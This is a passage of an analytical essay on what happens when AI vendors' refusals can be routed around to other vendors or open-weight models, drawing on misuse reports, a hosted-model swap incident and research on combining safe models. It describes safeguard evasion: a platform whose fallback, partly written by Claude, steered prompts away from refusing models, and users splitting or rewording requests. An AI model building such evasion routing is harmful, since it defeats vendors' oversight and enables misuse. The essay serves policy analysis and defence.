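The objection assumes that another agent can do the task and that refused users will switch to it, but some won't bother. An employee who asks for a colleague's passwords in a moment of anger may drop the idea overnight, or when the security lead calls. But the attacker that Hyrax described moved to an open-weight model and carried on.

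Running a large model at home takes skill and expensive hardware. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But this barrier mostly adds delay. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading models from a year or less before.

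A user can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to host the model. The price will deter hardly anyone, since open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Hosting does give another company a chance to notice misuse. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that model developers could work with specialised hosts on monitoring, because those hosts know which models their customers run. But some hosts deliberately keep no record of requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), for example, states that the company does not log the requests customers send to its endpoints. Such a host may have payment details, but it would have no transcript for an investigator to read.

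Honouring a refusal can prevent harm even when the user has another model at home. If the orchestrator sends the password request to the security lead, the company learns that an employee wants to break into a colleague's accounts and can protect those accounts. The company gets no such warning if the gateway silently passes the request to C.

Lambert's argument somewhat supports the idea that a model alone is not enough to cause serious harm. In early autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that made people predict disaster if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got into the wrong hands. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He became less confident in October, after a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks, but still largely held his view. His argument also implies that refusals are less valuable,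 because they prevent less if misuse seldom leads to serious harm.

#### Responsibility for what another would have done

Even if the employee would certainly get the program elsewhere, the company may have a reason not to write it. Suppose a man tells a pharmacist that he wants poison to kill his wife. The pharmacist can't excuse selling it to him by saying that the pharmacy across the road would have done so. The pharmacist would have knowingly taken part in a killing, and most people would hold both the pharmacist and the husband responsible.

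Someone who judges actions only by their results can reply that the wife is no safer if the pharmacist refuses. That is true if the other sale is certain, but it rarely is. The pharmacist would have to be confident about what a stranger will do, and has a financial reason to overestimate the chance that the stranger will sell.

The argument from responsibility is weaker in the case of the suspicious file. The pharmacist knows what the buyer intends, but the company learns from B's refusal only that something may be wrong. If the engineer has a good reason to analyse the file, asking C involves nobody in a crime. The argument therefore supports stopping when the harm is clear from the request, but not after every refusal.

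### What a partial barrier is worth

Refusals can be worthwhile even if they don't stop every harmful attempt. In the earlier invented example, vendor B refused 180 harmful and 490 harmless requests out of 10,000. A useful answer was worth $100 and a harmful one did $1,000 of damage. Suppose the company honours every refusal without review, and one in five of the people who made the harmful requests gives up. The rest get an equally good answer from an open-weight model.

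The refusals then stop 36 harmful attempts and prevent $36,000 of damage. If all 490 honest users lose their answers, the cost is $49,000. In that case the refusals do more harm than good, although they still prevent some damage.

But if attackers can switch models easily, many honest users can too. If four in five honest users get their answer elsewhere and lose only $10 worth of time each, while the rest get no answer, the cost falls to $13,720 and honouring the refusals is worthwhile.

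Honest users may find switching harder than criminals do, because employers restrict which tools their staff can use and criminals ignore such rules. A delay can also cost far more than $10, as it could have for Hugging Face's investigators after the break-in.

The share of attackers who must give up for the refusals to break even is:

break-even share = total cost to honest users ÷ (180 × damage per harmful answer)

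| Damage per harmful answer | If all honest users lose the answer | If four in five get it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 27% | 7.6% |
| $10,000 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| $100,000 | 0.27% | 0.08% |

For grave harms, then, the refusals are justified even if they stop fewer than one attacker in 300. For minor harms, they have to stop a substantial share to be justified, so the objection may well succeed. This difference is clear without an exact figure for how many people give up, but a company would want at least a rough one before setting a rule for the middle cases.

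Refusals prevent more damage if the attackers who persist have to use a weaker model. If the 144 who persist do only half as much damage with it, that prevents another $72,000. The refusals then save $108,000 in total, more than the $49,000 they would cost if every honest user lost the answer. If the weaker model is good enough for the task, this extra benefit disappears.

### When a weak model and a strong one work together

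An attacker can also combine a strong model that refuses with a weaker one that complies. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured how often models produced working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, which almost always refused, and the weaker open-weight model Llama 2 70B each succeeded in about 3% of attempts or fewer on their own, but together they succeeded in 43%.

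The size of the gain varied. The open-weight model Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of attempts on its own and 50% when combined with Claude 3 Opus. An AI model judged the results. All the models tested are now very old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. But the combinations generally did better when either model was stronger, which gives some reason to expect the problem to persist as models improve.

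This finding weakens the objection. In these tests, adding a stronger closed model made a large difference, which it would not have done if the open-weight model could already do everything an attacker wanted. A closed vendor's help can therefore add harm even when a compliant model is freely available. Jones and his co-authors make the same point about marginal risk, and conclude that testing each model separately can miss this added risk.

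This result is also a problem for anyone who relies on refusals, because Claude 3 Opus refused the harmful requests and combining it with the weak model still worked. Even a binding refusal has no effect on an attacker who runs the weak model outside the company's system.

### A fallback whose refusals disappeared

A company that sends refused tasks to C depends on C's safeguards, which can disappear without C's knowledge. In November 2026, without Prime Intellect's knowledge, an intruder replaced a copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it was hosting with a publicly available version altered to remove its refusals. According to Prime Intellect, the altered model was in place for a little over 53 hours, from 8 to 10 November.

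Prime Intellect later tested the altered model on three collections of harmful prompts:

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 |

The model's scores on a science test and a test of tool use did not change, so someone checking whether the service still worked well would have had no reason to suspect anything. This supports the claim that people can make a capable open-weight model refuse almost nothing without an obvious loss of ability.

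Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that the incident became public after OpenRouter, which had been sending requests to Prime Intellect's affected service, emailed its customers and one of them posted the message. Some of those customers may never have chosen Prime Intellect, since OpenRouter can pick which company hosts the model. Prime Intellect has not disclosed how many requests the altered copy answered or how the intruder got in. It says it found no evidence that anyone recorded customers' requests or the model's answers. It advised customers who depended on the model's refusals to review the answers they had received.

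A product company might have checked that the original model refused dangerous requests, then put it last on its list of models to try, after B. During those 53 hours, any harmful request that B refused could have reached the replacement, which would answer almost anything. If the company had stopped such requests after B refused them, the swap would have mattered only when B was down or had already accepted the task.

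The company could also regularly send C a few prompts that C normally refuses, and take C off the list if it starts answering them. The company should arrange this with C first, because C might otherwise treat the tests as misuse and suspend the account.

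## What misuse reports show about people who change vendor

Whether a refusal prevents harm depends partly on how many refused users take the task to another vendor. The best public evidence comes from AI vendors' reports about customers they have banned. Many of these customers used more than one vendor's models, but often for reasons unrelated to a refusal.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

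In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The user asked ChatGPT for a six-part plan. Operators would amplify negative comments about Takaichi, attack her stance on immigrants, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, encourage anger about American tariffs, and spread positive stories about life in Inner Mongolia. They would use fake accounts for some of this. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing to it for a while.

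At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six elements, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags.

OpenAI's investigators then searched for the campaign online and found one of the hashtags, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American tariffs, and many of the accounts had been created at about that time. One X account that used the hashtag had spent part of January insulting a Chinese dissident whom the user also described harassing. These matches would be hard to explain if the user had invented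 the campaign, though the user might have exaggerated it to impress a superior.

Hardly anyone saw the operation's posts. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically got no response, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably missed some of the posts.

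ChatGPT's refusal probably doesn't explain why the plan against Takaichi failed. In another case, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The difference in followers is a more likely explanation for that gap than anything ChatGPT wrote. Even if ChatGPT had helped with the plan against Takaichi, new accounts with no followers would still have had trouble finding an audience.

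It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The user's other status reports described operators widely using locally run AI models, mainly Chinese open-weight ones, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. The memes and comments OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models, and one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so another company's model probably made some of the pictures.

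None of this shows that another model wrote the plan, and press accounts that say the user took it to another vendor go beyond OpenAI's evidence. The user had already supplied the main elements and claimed that the province had 300 operators, who could have finished the plan themselves. If they did use an open-weight model on their own machines, no second vendor received the request. The case is good evidence that a refused task went ahead without the vendor that refused it, but weak evidence that the user changed vendor.

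### Changes of vendor to avoid safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a better-documented switch. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine makers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application also named a military research institute.

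Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Claude had been refusing some of the scientists' requests, so the platform's developers built a fallback that sent such requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

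The developers then redesigned the platform to route biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, they tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. The platform now avoided refusals instead of reacting to them, which also meant Anthropic would no longer see those requests.

Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers described to it as a fix for mistaken refusals. Some of the refusals may well have been mistaken, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the test checked only that a more permissive model received the prompt, not whether Anthropic's policy allowed the work. The code therefore automated policy shopping for every customer of the platform. Anthropic does not report how the competitor's model responded.

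The other clear case involves Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's investigators. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was secretly collecting other companies' model outputs to train its own models, and it wanted outputs on hacking tasks before releasing GLM-5.3. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable but gave up on it because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

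This is unusually direct evidence of motive, although it comes from a competitor that Zhipu was allegedly copying. Zhipu also had the other company's model solve the hacking problems and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

A third case involved a change of model within the same vendor. A researcher planning work on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among Anthropic's weakest models, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The safeguards had much the same effect as Anthropic's own fallback between Claude models.

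### Using several vendors for other reasons

Most published cases involving several vendors don't mention a refusal. In one, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI characters as real people. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the paid human workers who handled video calls, and a third model made profile pictures. The studio chose each model for a particular job. It had no refusals to avoid, since Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

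Other people spread their work over many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a China-linked group, which Google calls UNC5673, that used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share their cost. Another, UNC6201, tried to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts. Google says such methods get round usage limits and keep an operation going when a vendor bans an account. Some of these tools are also meant to get round safety measures, according to Google, but it reports no refusal in either case.

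A pool of accounts could still serve as a fallback after a refusal. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use autonomous systems made up of several agents. If such a system had access to a pool like UNC5673's, it could automatically send a refused request to the next vendor.

An operation in Kenya is harder to classify. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found a Claude account producing batches of 50 political tweets that were meant to look spontaneous. The person may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them, or may have been using both services all along. Even if they did move after the ban, the cause would have been the loss of an account, not a refused task.

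| Case | What the people used | Likely reason for using more than one | Did a refusal come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT, and possibly local Chinese models | Unclear | Yes, but a switch is unproven |
| Biology platform | Claude and more permissive models | To avoid Claude's refusals | Yes |
| Zhipu | Claude Fable, then Opus 4.6 and another vendor's model | Weaker safeguards | Fable's safeguards had hindered the work |
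| Dating apps | Claude, a small text model and an image model | Different jobs | No sign of one |
| Surveillance system in Mali | Claude to write the software, local models to run it | Different jobs | No sign of one |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts, and probably an image model | To avoid limits and detection, and to make pictures | No sign of one |
| UNC5673 | Pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts | Cost and scale | No sign of one |
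| Political tweets in Kenya | OpenAI's service and Claude | Unclear, possibly a ban | Unclear |

Using two vendors' models is poor evidence that either vendor refused a request. Lawfare describes research by OALABS on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group that overlaps with UNC5673, researched potential targets with Gemini and other AI tools. The hacker and the group could have wanted a second model for the same ordinary reasons a software company would.

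### Refused users who stay

Several people in Anthropic's report kept using Claude after it refused them, but changed their requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted a story that named real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. In China, a user linked to local security services asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

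An Iranian malware developer had similar success. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less reliably when the developer split the work into harmless-looking parts. None of these people needed a second vendor to get at least some of what they wanted.

Rewording a request is usually easier than moving to another vendor, so users have little reason to leave while rewording works. Zhipu left Fable only after the safeguards had held up. If this is typical, a vendor that makes its refusals harder to get around will drive more misusers to other vendors, and an increase in switching could mean that the safeguards are improving.

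### What criminals say they prefer

Security companies that watch criminal forums have evidence about people vendors no longer see. According to ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026), criminals who used to prefer the leading commercial models now prefer unrestricted open-weight models. Forum members complained that safeguards made commercial models unreliable for attacks, and one called OpenAI's GPT models "unusable for a long time now". The open-weight models were less capable but more predictable.

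ReliaQuest drew on forum discussions and incidents, which show what some criminals say and do but not how many changed models after a refusal. It found that criminals consider capability, reliability, cost and control over their operation, so some would probably choose an open-weight model even if commercial ones never refused, and those who start with one haven't switched.

Other forum data seem to point the opposite way. Transmit Security, which sells fraud-prevention software, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Transmit Security takes this as a sign that commercial models remain more popular. But complaints about ChatGPT's refusals also count as mentions, so both findings could be true. Satisfied users of a commercial model also have less reason to post about its restrictions, so ReliaQuest's forums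 could look more hostile to such models than criminals in general are.

Forums may also be getting less informative. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted over 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of the year, but SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that many of the tools have since disappeared from public view, as criminals run altered models privately. The people who have moved furthest from commercial vendors may therefore be the hardest to find on forums.

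### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. In a less selective search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A count of the published cases would therefore reflect what Anthropic found interesting more than what refused users usually do.

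Apart from one case of copying a model's outputs, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable or the more capable Mythos models. This is also hard to interpret, because the models' safeguards may have stopped people, people may have expected refusals and gone elsewhere, or Anthropic may have failed to notice the misuse.

Vendors also have a commercial interest in what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and stories about foreign competitors and unauthorised resellers support their case for controlling access. The stories may still be true, but outsiders can check only the parts that left traces elsewhere, such as the hashtag about Takaichi.

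Even a vendor's own records don't reliably show who chose its model. Anthropic found that in ten days Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Anthropic, mostly to Claude Opus. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance camera data to what they thought was Kimi. An investigator who saw only Claude's records might wrongly conclude that this person had switched from a Chinese vendor to an American one. In the opposite case, a group of criminals sold access to "Claude" that actually led to another model.

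The most serious limit is that each vendor sees only its own traffic. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user came back and asked for help with the paperwork. Anthropic learned about the biology platform's new routing because the developers were using Claude to write it. Vendors don't get this kind of evidence about people who leave and never return, especially those who move to an open-weight model, which Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes as an option outside monitored services.

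An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a vendor refuses 100 people who want to do harm:

- 30 stay and reword their requests.
- 10 go to another vendor but later return and reveal it.
- 40 go to another vendor for good.
- 20 give up.

The vendor can follow only the first 40 people. It sees that 10 of them, or 25%, changed vendor, although the true figure for the whole group is 50%. The other 60 stop sending requests, and the vendor can't distinguish the 40 who found help elsewhere from the 20 who gave up. The reports therefore can't show what share of people give up, which the break-even calculation for honouring refusals requires.

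## What a vendor could detect

When vendor B refuses the suspicious file and the gateway passes it to vendor C, the two vendors, the gateway and the product company each get different information about the switch.

### What each party sees

B sees its own refusal but usually can't see whether the engineer then went to C, asked a colleague or stopped work. Anthropic's billing gives it a small clue, because customers get a discount for retrying a refused request on a permitted Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the refusal comes with a token that works for five minutes within the same organisation, and Anthropic's servers store nothing about the token. A customer who uses the token has stayed with Claude, but Anthropic can't tell from an unused token what the customer did.

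B learns more if the user returns with work that builds on the refused task. Suppose the engineer comes back the next day, lists the internet addresses that the suspicious code contacts, and asks B to write a rule that detects them. Somebody has clearly analysed the file, but B can't tell whether it was C, a model on the company's own machines or a person. The Takaichi campaign came to light in much the same way. B also has to connect the new request to the refused one. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes adding up what a user obtains across separate sessions, but this depends on a stable user identifier, and the study doesn't cover activity spread over several accounts or model families.

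C may see even less than B. With a plain fallback list, C receives the original request and nothing about the refusal. If the product changes models partway through a conversation, C may receive the earlier messages, including B's refusal and its reasons. C could take these into account but can't check them, because the product company can delete a refusal before passing the conversation on, and a user can type a false one.

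The gateway handles both requests, so it could count how often one vendor accepts what another has refused. In the example, it has the file, B's refusal code, and C's answer a few seconds later. However, it misses refusals that look like ordinary answers, and some gateways keep no copy of the traffic. It also can't detect when an employee gives up on the company's assistant and opens C's own app.

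The product company can see the most. It knows who the engineer is and where the file came from, and it can log both vendors' replies, so it is best placed to judge whether a switch corrected a mistake or was policy shopping. But it also chose the vendors. On the biology platform that Anthropic banned, the developers who could see every refusal had also built the route around Claude. If vendors relied on product companies to report switches, they would hear mostly from companies that had done nothing wrong.

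### Flags, identifiers and hashes

Vendors already have tools for tracking misuse within their own services. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

Flags can also affect unrelated work. OpenAI said of GPT-5.6 that a run of risky-looking security or biology requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account. Activity in Codex could lead to checks in ChatGPT, and further risky activity made the checks last longer. But these flags cover only OpenAI's services, so a user who has been flagged there several times and then moves to C starts with no flags.

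A vendor may see a product with a thousand users as a single customer. To let the vendor tell users apart, the product company can send a code for each one, called a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but doesn't require them. The code can be a hash of the user's email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the address. When OpenAI is confident that a user has committed a serious violation, it can block only that user's identifier. It asks product companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, users without identifiers all share one account-level identity, so a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account.

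An identifier could also reveal a switch between vendors. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, explains that Vercel's gateway keeps the same identifier when a request moves to another vendor. If B is OpenAI and C is Anthropic, both receive the same identifier, in differently named fields. They could compare records and find that one user had sent requests to both within seconds. However, Vercel offers the identifier to confine a block to one user, not to help vendors compare records. A product company can also set a separate identifier for each vendor, which would hide the connection.

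Anthropic's sticky routing shows that a vendor can recognise a conversation from a hash, without keeping its text. But Anthropic keeps each routing record within the customer's organisation, and if the customer takes the conversation to another vendor, Anthropic receives no new hash to match.

### Why most flagged switches would be innocent

Even if vendors closed all these gaps and could detect every switch after a refusal, most of the people they flagged could still be innocent. Suppose vendors refuse 100,000 requests in a month, of which 5,000 are harmful and 95,000 are harmless. Suppose also that the senders take 60% of the harmful requests to another vendor, but only 30% of the harmless ones.

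| Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Refused, then taken to another vendor | 3,000 | 28,500 | 9.5% |
| Refused, then reworded to hide the reason and taken to another vendor | 900 | 285 | 76% |

In this example, someone with a harmful request is twice as likely to switch vendors as someone with a harmless one. More than 90% of the switches are still harmless, because far more of the refused requests were harmless. A better detector of switches wouldn't lower that share, because the example already assumes a perfect one and the 28,500 harmless switches are all real.

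A refused request is twice as likely to go to another vendor if it is harmful, so a switch only doubles the odds that the request is harmful, from 5:95 to 10:95. Automatic fallback weakens this evidence further. If a gateway sends every refused request to the next vendor, harmful and harmless requests are switched equally often, and the vendor can't learn anything about the sender from the switch.

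Reviewing all 31,500 switches at five minutes each would take 2,625 hours. To narrow the review, vendors would need a sign that is rare among honest users, such as rewording the request to hide the reason for the refusal. If people do this in 30% of the harmful switches and 1% of the harmless ones, as the table assumes, reviewers would have 1,185 cases to check, about three-quarters of them harmful, but would miss 2,100 harmful switches. Rewording is also hard to detect automatically, because the second request no longer matches the first.

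Counting repeated refusals may be less useful than it seems. A malware analyst might trigger B's cybersecurity classifier every working day, while someone planning a single serious crime might trigger a classifier once. A threshold on the number of refusals would flag the analyst first.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the refusals are. If half of all refused requests were harmful instead of 5%, the same difference in switching rates would make two-thirds of the switches harmful. A flag could then justify a closer look, but not a ban.

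### Charging for some refusals

The number of mistaken refusals also determines when a vendor can fairly charge for refusing. Anthropic charges for some refusals made before the model has written anything, and says it does this to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards "at scale". If refusals were free, someone could send thousands of versions of a forbidden request and pay only for the ones that got through.

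Suppose the vendor charges $10 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens, so it would cost about 0.4 cents, which an honest user would hardly notice. Even 100,000 such attempts would cost only $412. If each attempt included a file of 50,000 tokens, the total would be about $50,000. The charge therefore mainly discourages people with little money who send many long requests.

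Charging for refusals is harder to defend when the vendor is often wrong. If 5% of 1,000 charged refusals are mistaken, the vendor charges for refusing 50 honest requests. If 95% are mistaken, as in the invented month, it charges for refusing 950, and the senders may also have to pay vendor C. This explains why Anthropic charges only in categories, such as biology, where it has measured few mistakes. The engineer would pay nothing for a cybersecurity block that came before Claude started writing.

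Free refusals still count towards the customer's rate limits, which restrict how fast anyone can test the safeguards. When a refusal interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already sent, whatever the category. The company says it may change the list of charged categories as it keeps measuring its mistakes.

The charge for a refusal doesn't show that someone has switched vendors, and it could encourage them to switch. Someone who expects a refusal can avoid the charge by going straight to C, and then Anthropic never sees the request. Criminals may not pay at all. Anthropic found that attackers had used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any charges for refusals would have gone to the key's owner, who would also have appeared responsible for the attacks.

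### What vendors already share

Vendors do exchange information about serious threats. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three kinds of information it covers:

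- weaknesses in models, including ways to get past their safeguards
- threats, such as people or groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the forum.

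The suspicious file wouldn't obviously qualify, because an ordinary request that gets refused is neither a weakness in the model nor an attempt to break into it. If someone tried a known jailbreak on B after the refusal, B could share the jailbreak and perhaps details of the person behind it. The forum deliberately keeps the agreement narrow and warns that sharing information without context can overwhelm participants with noise, as a feed of every refusal would.

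Members have also used the forum to protect their businesses. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it to detect distillation, the use of one company's model outputs to train another company's model. So competitors can cooperate when they all stand to lose, but FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that antitrust law makes AI companies cautious about sharing large amounts of user data.

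Companies share some information directly with each other. In the cases described earlier, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender in Kenya, and Anthropic warned other vendors about the biology platform. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners among the sources its investigators use to find misuse, and says the team passes relevant findings to partners, governments and the public. These findings are far better evidence than a refusal code because they are backed by an investigation.

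The US government's information-sharing plans mostly concern threats other than sending refused tasks to another vendor. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described a planned centre where companies and agencies could exchange threat intelligence, software flaws and incident reports. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported plans for a separate group where AI developers and essential services would share flaws found by AI. Neither report mentions sharing refused requests.

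The case for sharing information about users is stronger for child abuse material than for malware analysis, because such material is illegal almost everywhere and vendors therefore have much less to agree on. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, calls on AI companies to join data-sharing programmes because they can see how offenders misuse their services.

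### A shared record of refusals

A shared record would let C check whether another vendor had already refused the file. Each entry could contain a code for the file, the date, the broad reason for the refusal and an expiry date. The record would be more useful if, like the life insurers' MIB exchange, it held checkable facts instead of decisions.

#### Matching without revealing the request

Vendors could match identical files by their hashes. Anthropic already uses hash-matching to find images of child abuse that users upload. An ordinary hash gives poor protection to a short request, though, because anyone can hash a list of likely requests and see which codes match. A method called private set intersection reduces this problem:

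1. B and C use the same public method to turn each file into a number, *x*.
2. B raises its numbers to a secret power, *b*, and C raises its own to a secret power, *c*. They do this in a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backwards.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list.
4. A file on both lists gives the same final number, because (*x*^*b*)^*c* = (*x*^*c*)^*b*. The other numbers reveal almost nothing about the files behind them.

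C could still learn what B had refused by adding guesses to its own list, so the vendors would have to limit the number of checks. The method also finds only exact matches. It would work if the gateway forwarded the suspicious file unchanged, but altering a single character would prevent a match. Vendors could look for similar meanings instead, but that would produce more false matches and expose more of what people had written.

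Matching people is no easier. If two products use different codes for the same employee, vendors will see two different people. Vendors could require a single identity everywhere, but that would let them assemble a history of a person's refused requests across unrelated products. That would be a very large intrusion to catch switches, more than 90% of which are innocent in the invented month.

#### Who could see the record

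If every member could browse the record, vendor C would learn what B's customers wanted and couldn't get, which is valuable sales information. A dishonest member could also use the record to find gaps in other vendors' safeguards. An independent body could keep the record instead and tell C only whether the file matched and what B had found. The body would still need rules for requests from police and governments. If a censoring vendor could add political refusals, the record could expose a student who had asked about a protest.

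The record would also need protection against false entries. An attacker could send a competitor's harmless program to B with an alarming request, so that B would refuse the request and add the file to the record. C should therefore inspect any file that matches the record, but never refuse because of the match alone.

#### Correcting a mistake

Mistakes are already hard to undo within one company. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Someone who thinks a check or block is wrong can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and, if possible, the request's ID. A thumbs-down on the answer doesn't lift the account-level checks. If vendors shared a record, one such mistake at B could also affect the engineer at C and every later vendor.

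Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for bans, since most banned users didn't appeal, or for refusals, since Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as being in an unsupported region. The figures show that a record on this scale would need a well-staffed appeals process.

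The engineer would have to know that an entry existed, see the reason for it and be able to challenge it. B should correct the entry, but the correction would have to reach every vendor that had received the match. An expiry date would limit the damage from mistakes that nobody reported.

A general record of refusals looks like a bad idea because it would hold mostly innocent requests and miss anyone who changed a few words. A narrow record of confirmed findings, such as files known to contain planted text, seems worth having, though it would only modestly extend what vendors already share about threats.

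### Models on private machines

Vendors' records cannot include requests to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a 2026 paper on synthetic images, notes that running a model locally removes the account controls of a hosted service and leaves whoever runs the model responsible for following the licence and the law. There is no vendor to flag the account, charge for a refusal or add an entry to a shared record. B might learn of the work only if the results turned up in a later request or in public.

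People who start with a private model leave no refusal for anyone to record. Others could avoid the record by using a host that keeps no logs, opening an account with C under another name, or finishing the work by hand.

Better detection could also push the most determined people towards private models. If two-thirds of the 3,000 harmful switches in the hypothetical month moved to private models, vendors would still see 28,500 harmless switches but only 1,000 harmful ones. The share of flagged switches that were harmful would fall from 9.5% to 3.4%, even though the total number of harmful switches had not changed.

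## Whether vendors' terms forbid asking elsewhere

Vendor B's contract could forbid a customer from taking a refused file to vendor C, even though vendor B may never find out. Most large vendors' terms prohibit bypassing safeguards. These clauses clearly cover tricking the vendor's own model, but it is less clear whether they cover asking another vendor's model.

### What the clauses prohibit

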